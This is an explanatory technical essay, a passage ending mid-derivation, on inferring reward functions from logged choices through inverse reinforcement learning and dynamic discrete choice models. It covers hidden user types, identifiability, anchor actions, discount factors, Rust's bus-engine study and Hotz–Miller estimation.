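# Inferring reward functions from logged choices when users have hidden types: can index restrictions cut the cost?

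## Learning what people want from records of their choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what reward someone was pursuing from a record of what they did. Economists use dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models for nearly the same purpose. These models describe a forward-looking decision-maker who picks from a short list of actions in each period. The decision-maker can be a person, a firm or an AI agent. In both fields, the analyst starts with a log of situations, the actions someone took in them, and the situations that followed. The log does not record the reward, meaning the immediate payoff of each action, so the analyst has to infer it.

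An app for serialized fiction produces a log of this kind. At the end of each chapter, a reader can pay to open the next one now, wait until it becomes free, or drop the story. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) fitted a model to 15 months of readership and payment data from one such platform. The data are not public, but econirl, a software package with estimators from both fields, includes simulated data that imitate them. Each row of the simulated data holds the chapter number, the length of the wait, whether the price is discounted, whether the reader paid for the previous chapter, and what the reader did next.

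Suppose a reader pays for chapters 4, 5 and 6, waits for chapter 7 and gives up at chapter 9. The reader may have valued the early chapters more than the money. Or chapter 6 may have been dull, and the reader paid for it only to reach chapter 7. In that case, the payment is weak evidence about how much the reader liked chapter 6 and much better evidence about what they expected from later chapters. Any method for inferring rewards from this log has to separate the immediate payoff of a choice from the value of what it leads to.

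### Why infer a reward instead of writing one down

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. A fixed objective is fine for some tasks, such as chess, where a designer can specify a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the system can learn to play through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). For many other tasks, nobody knows what reward to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields, borrow the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Even a plausible reward can leave out things people care about. They cite a racing experiment in which software rewarded for lap time matched human speed but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way, presumably because human drivers care about more than lap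 time.

Copying people's choices without inferring a reward often works while circumstances stay the same. But the app's owner may want to know what readers would do if every third chapter were free, and if the app has never tried that, there are no choices to copy. An analyst who has inferred the reward can work out the best response to the new rules. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes that used this approach. The tax on new cars had hardly varied, so the researchers estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax and computed what they would do under others. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

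*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that sees only engagement, while its users have inconsistent preferences. In that model, people can have long sessions and get very little out of them, and a series of changes can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. DDC and the standard forms of IRL rule this out by assuming that, apart from a particular kind of randomness, people choose what is best by their own reward. This is a strong assumption for an app full of cliffhangers.

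### States, rewards and values

Both fields model the reader's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state s is everything on record that bears on the decision. In econirl's imitation there are 30 chapters, five lengths of wait, two prices and two payment histories, which makes 600 states. The action a is to pay, wait or exit. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance doesn't depend on anything earlier. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At β = 0.95, a payoff twenty periods away counts a little over a third as much as the same payoff today. The last component is the reward r(s,a), which economists call flow utility.

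The action value Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of everything that follows, assuming the decision-maker chooses well from then on. V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action.

In the textbook version the reader always takes the action with the highest Q, and V(s) is simply that highest Q. This version cannot survive contact with a log. It implies that everyone in the same state does the same thing, so two readers who face the same chapter, wait and price and choose differently are enough to refute it. Both fields therefore use a softened version:

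Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′), with the sum over next states s′

V(s) = σ · log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), with the sum over actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), with the sum over all actions b

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation. The third is the logit, or softmax, rule, which gives the choice probability π(a|s), the probability of action a given the observed state s. Economists call this the "conditional choice probability" and machine-learning researchers call it the "policy". The number σ sets the amount of randomness. When σ is near zero, the best action has almost all the probability, and the model approaches the textbook version. When σ is very large, all actions are nearly equally likely. Doubling both σ and all the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, so analysts usually fix σ at 1 and read rewards in those units.

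The expression for V(s) is a smooth approximation of the highest Q. It always exceeds the highest Q, but by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 1.1 for three actions and σ = 1. The equations have exactly one solution. Starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the latest result into the right-hand side converges to that solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most β.

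### Two explanations of the same randomness

In DDC, the randomness comes from shocks, which are temporary influences on a single choice that the decision-maker knows about and the analyst can't see. For example, a long train ride might make the next chapter worth paying for tonight. Each action a has its own shock ε(a), and the reader picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The choice isn't random to the reader, but the analyst sees only s and can at best say how often the reader picks each action.

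The softmax rule then depends on the distribution of the shocks. DDC models usually assume a Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution, largely for convenience. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, so the expression for V(s) above gives the average value of the best option exactly. Normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but the analyst would have to approximate integrals by computer.

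In maximum causal entropy IRL, the decision-maker chooses the action probabilities directly, without shocks, and gets a bonus for spreading them out. The bonus is σ times the entropy of the policy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. ("Causal" means that the entropy counts randomness in the choices but not in what happens next.) With σ = 1, the decision-maker chooses the probabilities in each state to maximize the average Q plus H. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) + a constant, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the result is the softmax rule again. Substituting it back gives the same V(s).

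The two models agree because the entropy bonus in one equals the average benefit, in the other, of being able to respond to one's shocks. That benefit is the average shock on the action the reader chooses. An action that is rarely the best one needs a large shock to make it so. For Gumbel shocks with mean zero, the average shock on a chosen action is −σ log π(a|s). With σ = 1, this is about 4.6 for an action the reader takes one time in a hundred and about 0.1 for one the reader takes nine times in ten. Averaging over the reader's choices gives σ times the entropy, which is the bonus in the other model.

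Rawat and Rust state that maximum causal entropy IRL is mathematically equivalent to DDC with extreme value shocks, and call the first "nearly isomorphic" to the second. The equivalence needs three assumptions on the DDC side: the reward and shock are additive; the shocks are drawn independently each period and do not directly affect the next state; and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Kang (2026) gives a proof with explicit constants in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, then the same reward and discount factor produce the same Q, choice probabilities and distribution of logs in both models. A different shock mean shifts every Q by the same constant, which does not affect choices.

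The softmax rule alone is not enough for this. An early Bayesian form of IRL used the rule for the choice itself but computed Q from the textbook equation, with a hard maximum. Rawat and Rust interpret this as treating randomness as error, so that the decision-maker makes mistakes now but plans as though there will be no mistakes or shocks later. This different model can lead to different inferred rewards from the same log.

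A log of states and actions cannot show which story is true of people because, as Kang notes, the two models are statistically indistinguishable on such data. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of their own behaviour. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, mention a second reading that avoids this problem by treating entropy as the analyst's tool rather than part of anyone's taste. Among all the patterns of behaviour that match certain averages in the data, the analyst picks the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond those averages. The difference between the two stories could still matter for an assistant that acts on the reader's behalf. If shocks are real, the reader had a reason for paying tonight, and an assistant that learned of the train ride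 could do better than one that pays at random with the right frequency. The assistant would have no such reason to discover if the reader simply had a taste for variety.

For estimation, though, a result about rewards in logit DDC also applies to maximum causal entropy IRL under the assumptions above, and vice versa.

### Hidden types

A shock lasts for only one choice, but readers also differ in lasting ways that are usually missing from the log too. A hidden type is a lasting difference that affects choices but that the analyst cannot see. Without any prior labels for readers, Lee and colleagues found two dominant groups on their platform, which they call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read". Together, the two groups account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

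The simulated readers in econirl illustrate the problem with ignoring types. Of these readers, 40 per cent are payers and 60 per cent are waiters. They consider only the immediate reward, which keeps the arithmetic short, and exit is worth 0 to all of them. The table applies the softmax rule to a state with a discounted price and the shortest wait. Its last row gives the single reward that would reproduce the average behaviour of all readers.

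| | Reward of paying | Reward of waiting | Pays | Waits | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | −1.7 | −3.0 | 14.8% | 4.0% | 81.1% |
| Waiter | −5.0 | −2.0 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 87.6% |
| Everyone, one reward | −2.6 | −2.3 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 85.0% |

The percentages in the last row are pooled choice probabilities, averaged over the population of hidden types. The single reward fits them perfectly but matches no type of reader. It implies a slight preference for waiting over paying, whereas payers clearly prefer to pay and waiters hardly ever pay.

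It also predicts badly. Suppose a reader has just paid and meets the same price and wait at the next chapter. If shocks were the only source of variation, the chance of a second payment would still be 6.3 per cent. With types, the first payment makes it 94 per cent likely that this reader is a payer, and the chance of a second payment rises to 14 per cent. This persistence across one person's choices is the evidence for types, and mixture models rely on it to estimate a reward for each type and that type's share of the population. The documentation for econirl's *AIRL-Het*, an estimator for populations of this kind, likewise describes the type as belonging to the person rather than being drawn anew at each decision.

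*Faster estimation of dynamic discrete choice models using index invertibility* (Bunting and Ura, 2024) allows the hidden part of the state to change over time, as a reader's budget might after losing a job. A permanent type is the special case in which the hidden part does not change. Van der Laan and colleagues count artificial agents among those whose rewards one might infer. A log that mixes agents with different instructions would have hidden types, just as a log that mixes readers with different budgets would.

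### Computing time and data

Inferring a reward is demanding in two ways. The first is the computing time that an estimate takes. In the 600-state reading problem, one round of the soft Bellman equation sums over 600 next states for each of 1,800 pairs of state and action, or about 1.1 million terms. At β = 0.95, it can take some 135 rounds to shrink the error a thousandfold. A modern computer can do this easily, but the analyst may need to repeat it for a great many candidate rewards. The work also grows quickly with detail. Adding one state variable with ten levels raises the number of states to 6,000 and multiplies the work per round by a hundred.

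Data cost is the number of observations needed for a given accuracy. For the usual estimators, the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many readers. Van der Laan and colleagues try to reduce the number of readers needed by designing estimators with the smallest large-sample variance that the assumptions permit.

Hidden types increase both the computation and the data needed. The analyst has to solve the reader's problem for each type, and the likelihood (the function that scores how well candidate rewards fit the log) may have several peaks, so the analyst has to run the search from several starting points. Types with nearly identical behaviour also take much larger samples to separate, according to econirl's documentation, and a faster computer doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

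Bunting and Ura prove that some DDC models with hidden types have a property called index invertibility, which implies linear equations that the true reward weights must satisfy. In their simulations, an estimator that searches only among weights satisfying those equations ran on average more than 21 times faster than standard approaches. In large samples it gives the same answer as the slower estimator it replaces, with the same precision, so it saves computing time but the analyst needs as many observations as before. Bunting and Ura derived their equations for economic models and tested them on simulated firms deciding whether to enter a market. Do the same equations hold in inverse reinforcement learning, when the log comes from human users who want different things or from AI agents? If so, would they reduce computing time there, or the number of observations needed?

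## What recorded choices reveal about a reward, and what they leave open

With an endless log from the reading app, an analyst would have no sampling error and would know every choice and transition probability exactly. The analyst still could not work out the readers' reward, because many different rewards lead to exactly the same choices. A faster search among reward weights is of little use until something singles out one of them.

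### Choice probabilities give differences in Q

The denominator of the softmax rule is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. With σ = 1, taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who published it in 1993. One of econirl's simulated payers pays 14.8 per cent of the time and exits 81.1 per cent of the time. The logarithm of 14.8/81.1 is −1.7, so the Q of paying is 1.7 below the Q of exiting. This reader cares only about the immediate reward, so −1.7 is also the difference in reward. For a reader who looks ahead, it would combine the payoff of paying with the value of being able to keep reading.

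The inversion also works for shocks that are not Gumbel, with another function in place of the logarithm. But the analyst has to assume the shock distribution. Choices alone cannot identify that distribution, the discount factor, or the preferences for one reference action (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*).

The analyst can recover only differences in Q between actions in the same state, because adding 100 to the Q of every action in a state changes no choice probability. The reading problem has 600 states and three actions, so there are 1,800 unknown rewards. The three probabilities in each state add up to one, so the log provides only 1,200 independent numbers, which is 600 too few, or one for each state.

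### The rewards that fit equally well

The missing number in each state is its value, V(s). The softmax rule implies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β · E[V(s′)]

where E is the average over the states that can follow action a in state s. The analyst knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function of the state will do in its place. Whatever function the analyst puts in, the formula returns a reward that reproduces the choice probabilities exactly and has that function as its value.

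The same family can be written without V. If r is one reward that fits, then so is

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

for any function h of the state, and no other reward fits. The added terms cancel over time. A reader who moves to state s′ collects βh(s′) now and pays h(s′) next period, which is worth βh(s′) today. Only −h at the starting state survives, and nothing the reader does can change that. Machine-learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping.

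Setting V to zero everywhere gives one member of the family, log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. This reward describes someone with nothing to plan for. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly make this assumption. These methods give each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which amounts to treating the person as short-sighted.

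For some purposes, it doesn't matter which member the analyst picks. van der Laan and colleagues show that log π is good enough for comparing two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, because switching to another member changes the value of every policy by the same amount. It is also good enough for predicting what readers would do if the app removed the option to wait. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that extends this to changes that raise or lower rewards by known amounts.

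The term β · E[h(s′)] depends on where actions lead, so a reward that fits perfectly under the old transitions partly depends on those transitions and may not fit when they change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. The experimenters trained one ant with an imitation method whose implied reward depends on the training conditions, and the ant failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. With a reward from a method that fits h separately, the disabled ant learned to crawl.

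### Fixing the reward of one action

The classical remedy in economics is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst assumes to be known in every state. This supplies the one number per state that was missing. In the reading app, the natural anchor is exit. Lee, Sudhir and Wang set its reward to zero and assume that nothing follows it. Kang notes that in a well-known DDC model of a bus company, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its payoff is specified as part of the model.

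A smaller replacement problem shows how an anchor works. A machine has a part that is either new or old. Each period the operator keeps the part, which makes it old next period, or replaces it, which makes it new. The analyst assumes that replacing has reward 0 in both states, β = 0.9 and σ = 1. In the log, the operator replaces a new part 10 per cent of the time and an old part 50 per cent of the time.

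1. The log ratios give the differences in Q between keeping and replacing. They are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for a new part and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for an old one.
2. Replacing has the same reward and the same consequence in both states, so its Q is 0.9 · V(new) in both. Since V(s) = Q(s,replace) − log π(replace|s), the difference V(new) − V(old) is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or 1.61.
3. An operator who keeps the part starts the next period with an old one instead of a new one, which costs 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45 in today's terms. The immediate reward of keeping has to make up for this on top of the difference in Q. It is therefore 2.20 + 1.45 = 3.65 for a new part and 0 + 1.45 = 1.45 for an old one.

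Running an old part must be worth 1.45 to an operator who replaces old parts half the time, because it leaves the operator in a worse position next period. The even split looks like indifference, so an analyst who ignored the next period could wrongly conclude that running an old part is worth nothing.

With more states, step 2 becomes a system of linear equations with one unknown value per state. Kang proves that the system has exactly one solution, using the same shrinking-error argument that applies to the soft Bellman equation. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, instead of relying on a single anchor action, the analyst can use the average reward in each state over some fixed mixture of actions. They suggest that this average might come from separate data with observed rewards. If an app had trustworthy satisfaction ratings for a random sample of readers, the analyst could use them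 for this purpose.

### When the anchor is wrong

Suppose replacing really costs 2 in both states. Then all four true rewards are 2 lower than the analyst thinks. This is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice under any transitions.

The error causes problems when it differs between states. Suppose the supplier takes back new parts for free, but replacing an old part costs 2. Repeating the three steps with this anchor gives keep rewards of 5.45 and 1.25. These rewards and the earlier ones both fit the log perfectly. Now suppose the manufacturer improves the part, so that a new one has an even chance of still being new after a period of use. Solving the soft Bellman equation again with these transitions gives the last column of the table.

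| Reward | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old | Replaces old parts before | Replaces old parts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing is free | 3.65 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| Replacing an old part costs 2 | 5.45 | 1.25 | 0 | −2 | 50% | 78% |
| Log of the choice probabilities | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.69 | 50% | 50% |

If the second row is correct, an analyst who assumed free replacement will predict 64 per cent but observe 78 per cent. The third row gives the worst forecast because it makes every state worth zero under any transitions, so changing the transitions could never affect behaviour.

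Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction" because it rules out no pattern of choices. For the same reason, no log from a single environment can refute it. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". They are making a different point from Kang, and theirs is the one that matters for forecasting.

In an example from Kalouptsidi and colleagues, a firm decides each period whether to be in a market, and the analyst assumes that it gets nothing for its equipment when it leaves. If the equipment has scrap value, the analyst will underestimate what a firm gains from entering, and so will also underestimate the entry cost that explains why so few firms enter. Errors of this kind can reverse the predicted effect of an entry subsidy. This happens, for instance, when the estimated entry cost is negative, because a subsidy that removes a fifth of it then makes entry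 look less attractive.

### Doing without an anchor

An analyst who could watch the same operator with the improved part would see whether the replacement rate went to 64 or 78 per cent, the two values in the last column of the table. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a second environment works in general. If two softmax decision-makers have the same reward but face different transitions or discount the future differently, their choice probabilities together determine the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough.

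For each state and action, the formula for r must give the same answer in both environments. This gives one linear equation per state–action pair, where the unknowns are the values of each state in each environment. The environments differ enough if these equations determine the values up to a common constant, as the four equations in four unknowns do in the replacement problem. When the environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. It is therefore worth checking whether the environments will differ enough before running the experiment.

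*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three decision-makers and to pairs who differ only in their discount factors. According to Rawat and Rust, it also proves that choices observed in sufficiently varied environments can predict behaviour in a new one even when they don't fully determine the reward.

A platform can use this by assigning readers at random to shorter or longer waits. Random assignment makes it plausible that the two groups have the same preferences, which would be a much stronger assumption for readers in two different countries.

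**A reward with few parameters.** The analyst can instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of recorded features such as price, wait and chapter number. If ten weights determine all 1,800 rewards, most functions h are ruled out, because adding β · E[h(s′)] − h(s) would produce a reward that no set of weights can match. A unique answer requires fewer weights than independent choice probabilities, but having fewer doesn't guarantee one. For some h, the added term may itself be a weighted sum of the features, and then two sets of weights fit equally well.

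This assumption has an advantage over an anchor because the analyst can test it. With 1,200 independent probabilities and only ten weights, there are far more equations than unknowns, and Magnac and Thesmar note that such extra restrictions can be used to test the model. A poor choice of features may therefore show up as a poor fit. But if a missing feature is correlated with one that the analyst included, the result may instead be a precise but wrong estimate.

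Kalouptsidi and colleagues bound predictions instead of estimating a single reward. They make only assumptions that are easy to defend, such as that entry costs are positive and that profits rise with demand, and compute the range of predictions consistent with those assumptions and the data. When the prediction is a single number, such as average welfare, its possible values form an interval under mild conditions. The endpoints can be found by minimizing and maximizing the prediction over all admissible rewards.

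In the replacement problem, suppose the analyst is sure only that replacing a new part is free and that replacing an old one costs between 0 and 2. The predicted replacement rate for old parts then lies between 64 and 78 per cent, which may be all a spare-parts supplier needs to know.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply the method to a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which ranked three kinds of export subsidy, with subsidies for entry costs last. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if scrap values are the same in every state. If they can vary, entry subsidies might come out ahead. Similarly, in the replacement problem, an error in the anchor did harm only if it was uneven.

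### The discount factor

The analysis so far took β as given. In the replacement problem with free replacement, the reward of keeping a part is the log ratio plus β × 1.61. The keep rewards are 2.20 and 0 at β = 0, and 3.65 and 1.45 at β = 0.9. Every β in between also fits the logged choices, so an impatient operator who is indifferent to running old parts makes the same choices as a patient one who likes running them.

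Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, report that most empirical studies fix the annual discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99. Several studies that estimated it found values below 0.9, so the convention may overstate how patient people are.

Estimating β takes outside knowledge about the reward. If the analyst knew that keeping an old part is worth exactly 1, β would have to be 1/1.61, or 0.62. Under standard assumptions, knowing that two state–action pairs have the same reward narrows β to at most as many values as there are states. For the reading app that could mean 600 candidates, so Hao and colleagues rule out more of them with further assumptions about the reward's shape, such as that it rises steadily with some variable. In the replacement problem, though, assuming that newer is better would eliminate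 nothing, because keeping a new part is worth 2.20 more than keeping an old one at every β.

### When people do not choose well

An anchor, a second environment or a short list of features can identify the reward only if the softmax model is true. The model requires people to plan well, apart from their random shocks, and to know the real transition probabilities. A reader who pays for chapter 7 wrongly believing that it resolves the cliffhanger doesn't know those probabilities.

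Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that logged choices cannot rule out any reward if the analyst assumes nothing about how well people choose. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. The analyst observes only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour.

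A reader who pays for every chapter may love the story and plan sensibly, want nothing and pay by reflex, or hate the story and reliably pick the worst available option. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help rule out the last two, implausible as they sound.

The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that together generate the behaviour can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because they contain the information needed to compute it. The silly explanations come close to this minimum. One uses a planner that ignores the reward and reproduces the behaviour directly. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that maximizes the immediate reward. This second reward closely resembles log π,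 the reward in the last row of the table. A realistic account of human preferences and biases has to be longer. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize turns any such account into another of about the same length.

More environments don't necessarily help here, although they did with an ordinary softmax decision-maker. The two reversals cancel in every environment, so the reversed pair always implies the same behaviour as the original.

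This argument is logically hard to fault, though its simplicity result is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and rely on the claim that any reasonable language has short programs for operations like reversing a sign. What counts as reasonable is an open question, but it would be odd to rest the case for human preferences on a language that needs a long program to reverse a sign.

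Inference can start from assumptions about people. People constantly judge one another to be forgetful, impulsive or short-sighted, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and they propose building such assumptions into the inference method. They also cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, including a tendency to overvalue the present. That can work because the researchers specify in advance which biases to look for.

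How much the reversed pair matters also depends on what the reward is for. It does little harm to an economist forecasting sales after a price change, because it gives the same forecasts as the correct pair. But an assistant that acted on the reversed reward would work towards whatever the reader most wants to avoid.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied a more ordinary case than outright reversal, in which the analyst uses a standard model of behaviour that is only somewhat wrong. In work published in 2024, they concluded that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One error they consider is a wrong discount factor. In the replacement problem, for example, an analyst who assumes that a patient operator is completely short-sighted fits the log perfectly, but then predicts no response at all to the improved part.

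Skalse and Abate's conclusion concerns how large the errors can get, not how large they usually are. Systematic mistakes are still a particular worry for the softmax model, which treats deviations from the best action as independent from one choice to the next. If a reader makes the same regrettable purchase every night, the model can't count it as a mistake and instead treats it as evidence of a strong preference, which grows stronger with each further night of data.

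### What index constraints take for granted

In Bunting and Ura's equations, a constraint matrix multiplied by the reward weights equals zero. These equations can't help to choose among rewards that fit the log equally well and satisfy the model's assumptions. The analyst estimates the matrix from the log without knowing the weights. If two sets of weights imply the same log, and both belong to models with index invertibility, either could be the true one, so both must satisfy the equations. The equations can exclude a set that fits equally well only if it violates the model's assumptions.

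The equations alone also do not determine the reward. Weights of zero always satisfy them, and any set of weights that satisfies them still does so when multiplied by ten or when every sign is reversed. Reversing the signs turns everything a reader likes into something the reader dislikes. An analyst therefore needs an anchor, a second environment or a restricted form of reward, along with a credible model of how people choose, before the constraints can help find a definite answer.

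## The nested fixed point and choice-probability estimators

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of K recorded features f, with unknown weights θ:

r(s,a) = θ₁·f₁(s,a) + … + θ_K·f_K(s,a)

The best estimate is the set of weights that makes the logged choices most likely. There is no direct formula for the choice probabilities given the weights, because the probabilities depend on the values V(s), which the analyst has to compute numerically.

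### Solving the problem again for every guess

The economist John Rust dealt with this by brute force. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used what he called a nested fixed point algorithm:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows each combination of state and action.
2. Pick trial weights and compute the reward of every action in every state.
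3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those rewards. (Its solution is a "fixed point" because substituting it into the equation returns it unchanged.)
4. Apply the softmax rule and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the logged choices. The total is the log-likelihood.
5. Adjust the weights in a direction that raises the log-likelihood and go back to step 2, until no small adjustment helps.

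Step 3 is an inner loop that runs in full for every set of weights the outer loop tries. Running it by repeated substitution is slow when people are patient. At the monthly discount factor Rust used, 0.9999, shrinking the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 69,000 rounds.

Newton's method is much faster than repeated substitution. If the analyst holds the choice probabilities fixed, the values satisfy a system of linear equations, one for each state, which a computer can solve exactly. The new values imply new choice probabilities and therefore new linear equations, and a few of these steps are usually enough. Rust's program starts with a few rounds of substitution, which take little computation, and then switches to Newton steps.

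### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust tested the algorithm on the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher had to decide whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. He gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to the 104 most recently purchased buses, which provided 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 replacements.

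The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. Keeping an engine at step x has reward −0.001·θ·x, and replacing it has reward −RC. The weight θ sets how fast running costs rise with mileage, and the weight RC is the cost of a replacement. Running costs include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust could not observe this loss directly and had to infer it from Zurcher's choices.

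For the 37 buses from 1975, Rust estimated RC at 10.1 and θ at 2.29. Replacing one of their engines cost $7,513, so a unit of reward is worth about $746, and monthly running costs rise by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. For the newer buses, Rust put the increase at $3.75. This steeper rise explains why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though they cost about 25 per cent more to replace.

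The estimates are imprecise. The standard error of θ, which measures its typical sampling error, is 0.64 for the 1975 buses, more than a quarter of the estimate. A faster algorithm would not have helped, because there were only 33 replacements in the data.

Rust also fitted a short-sighted version of the model with β = 0. On the 1975 buses, it fits only a little worse than the forward-looking version (p = 0.053). Pooling all 104 buses gives much stronger evidence against the short-sighted version, but pooling assumes that the groups share the same weights, which Rust's own tests reject. The short-sighted version's implied costs are a better reason to doubt it. By the same conversion into dollars, an engine with 300,000 miles on it would cost over $4,000 a month more to run than a new one, compared with about $100 more in the forward-looking version. Rust could not narrow β down any further,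 since 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted about equally well.

Unlike most analysts, Rust could also consult the decision-maker. He showed Zurcher the replacement rates implied by several formulas for running costs. Zurcher picked the rates that level off at 7 or 8 per cent a month after 350,000 miles, which came from the linear formula above and from one with a square root.

One of Rust's tests is relevant to hidden types. If shocks are independent from month to month, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once the mileage is known. The 1975 buses passed this test, but the newer ones clearly failed it, as did all the buses pooled together. Rust suggested that lasting differences between buses might be the reason.

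Even in 1987, the inner loop was not always the slowest part of estimation. On an IBM PC, solving the 90-state problem once took about a minute, and computing the likelihood and its derivatives over some 16,000 monthly observations took another three.

### A dispute about the inner loop

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed removing the inner loop. They treat the values V(s) as unknowns alongside the weights, and the soft Bellman equation as a list of constraints, one per state. A general-purpose optimizer adjusts the weights and values together, and the constraints have to hold only at the end of the search. This gives the same estimates as Rust's algorithm. On simulated bus data, Su and Judd found their approach up to three orders of magnitude faster.

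In a comment with the same title, Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) traced most of that advantage to the version of the nested algorithm that Su and Judd had used. That version used only repeated substitution and needed nearly 750,000 rounds for one estimate at β = 0.995. With Newton steps added, the algorithm needed about 146 rounds of substitution and 55 Newton steps. The nested algorithm and constrained optimization then each finished in less than a tenth of a second. At that discount factor, the nested algorithm converged in all 1,250 runs and constrained optimization converged in 1,206.

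The nested algorithm was also much faster on large samples. Based on Iskhakov and colleagues' trend lines, it would take about 1.2 seconds on a million observations, and constrained optimization would take about 16. The nested algorithm solves the decision problem without using the data, whereas the optimizer repeatedly processes the whole data set to compute derivatives for hundreds of unknowns.

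Rust co-wrote the comment and had a stake in the result, but he and his coauthors ran Su and Judd's own code for the constrained version. Their explanation is also convincing, because at β = 0.995 a round of substitution removes only half a per cent of the remaining error. They still recommended constrained optimization for moderate samples, since the analyst doesn't have to program a special solver.

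### Estimating the choice probabilities first

Both of these approaches compute what a decision-maker with the trial weights would do in the future, but the log already records what people went on to do. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, used this to avoid solving the decision problem during the search. They studied married couples' choices about contraception, using a model that tracked each couple's history of births. This created so many states that solving the model repeatedly would have taken too much computation.

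When the reward is linear in features, as above, the method has three steps. As before, E averages over the possible next states, and σ is 1.

**Step 1.** Estimate the choice probabilities π(a|s) and the transition probabilities from frequencies in the log.

**Step 2.** For each feature, compute the discounted total that someone with those choice probabilities will accumulate from each state onwards:

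F_k(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( f_k(s,a) + β · E[F_k(s′)] ), with the sum over actions a

Then do the same for the shocks, which average −log π(a|s) on a chosen action:

B(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( −log π(a|s) + β · E[B(s′)] )

These are K + 1 systems of linear equations, each with one unknown per state. None contains the weights, so the analyst has to solve them only once.

**Step 3.** Write the action values as

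Q(s,a) = Σ θ_k · ( f_k(s,a) + β · E[F_k(s′)] ) + β · E[B(s′)], with the sum over features k

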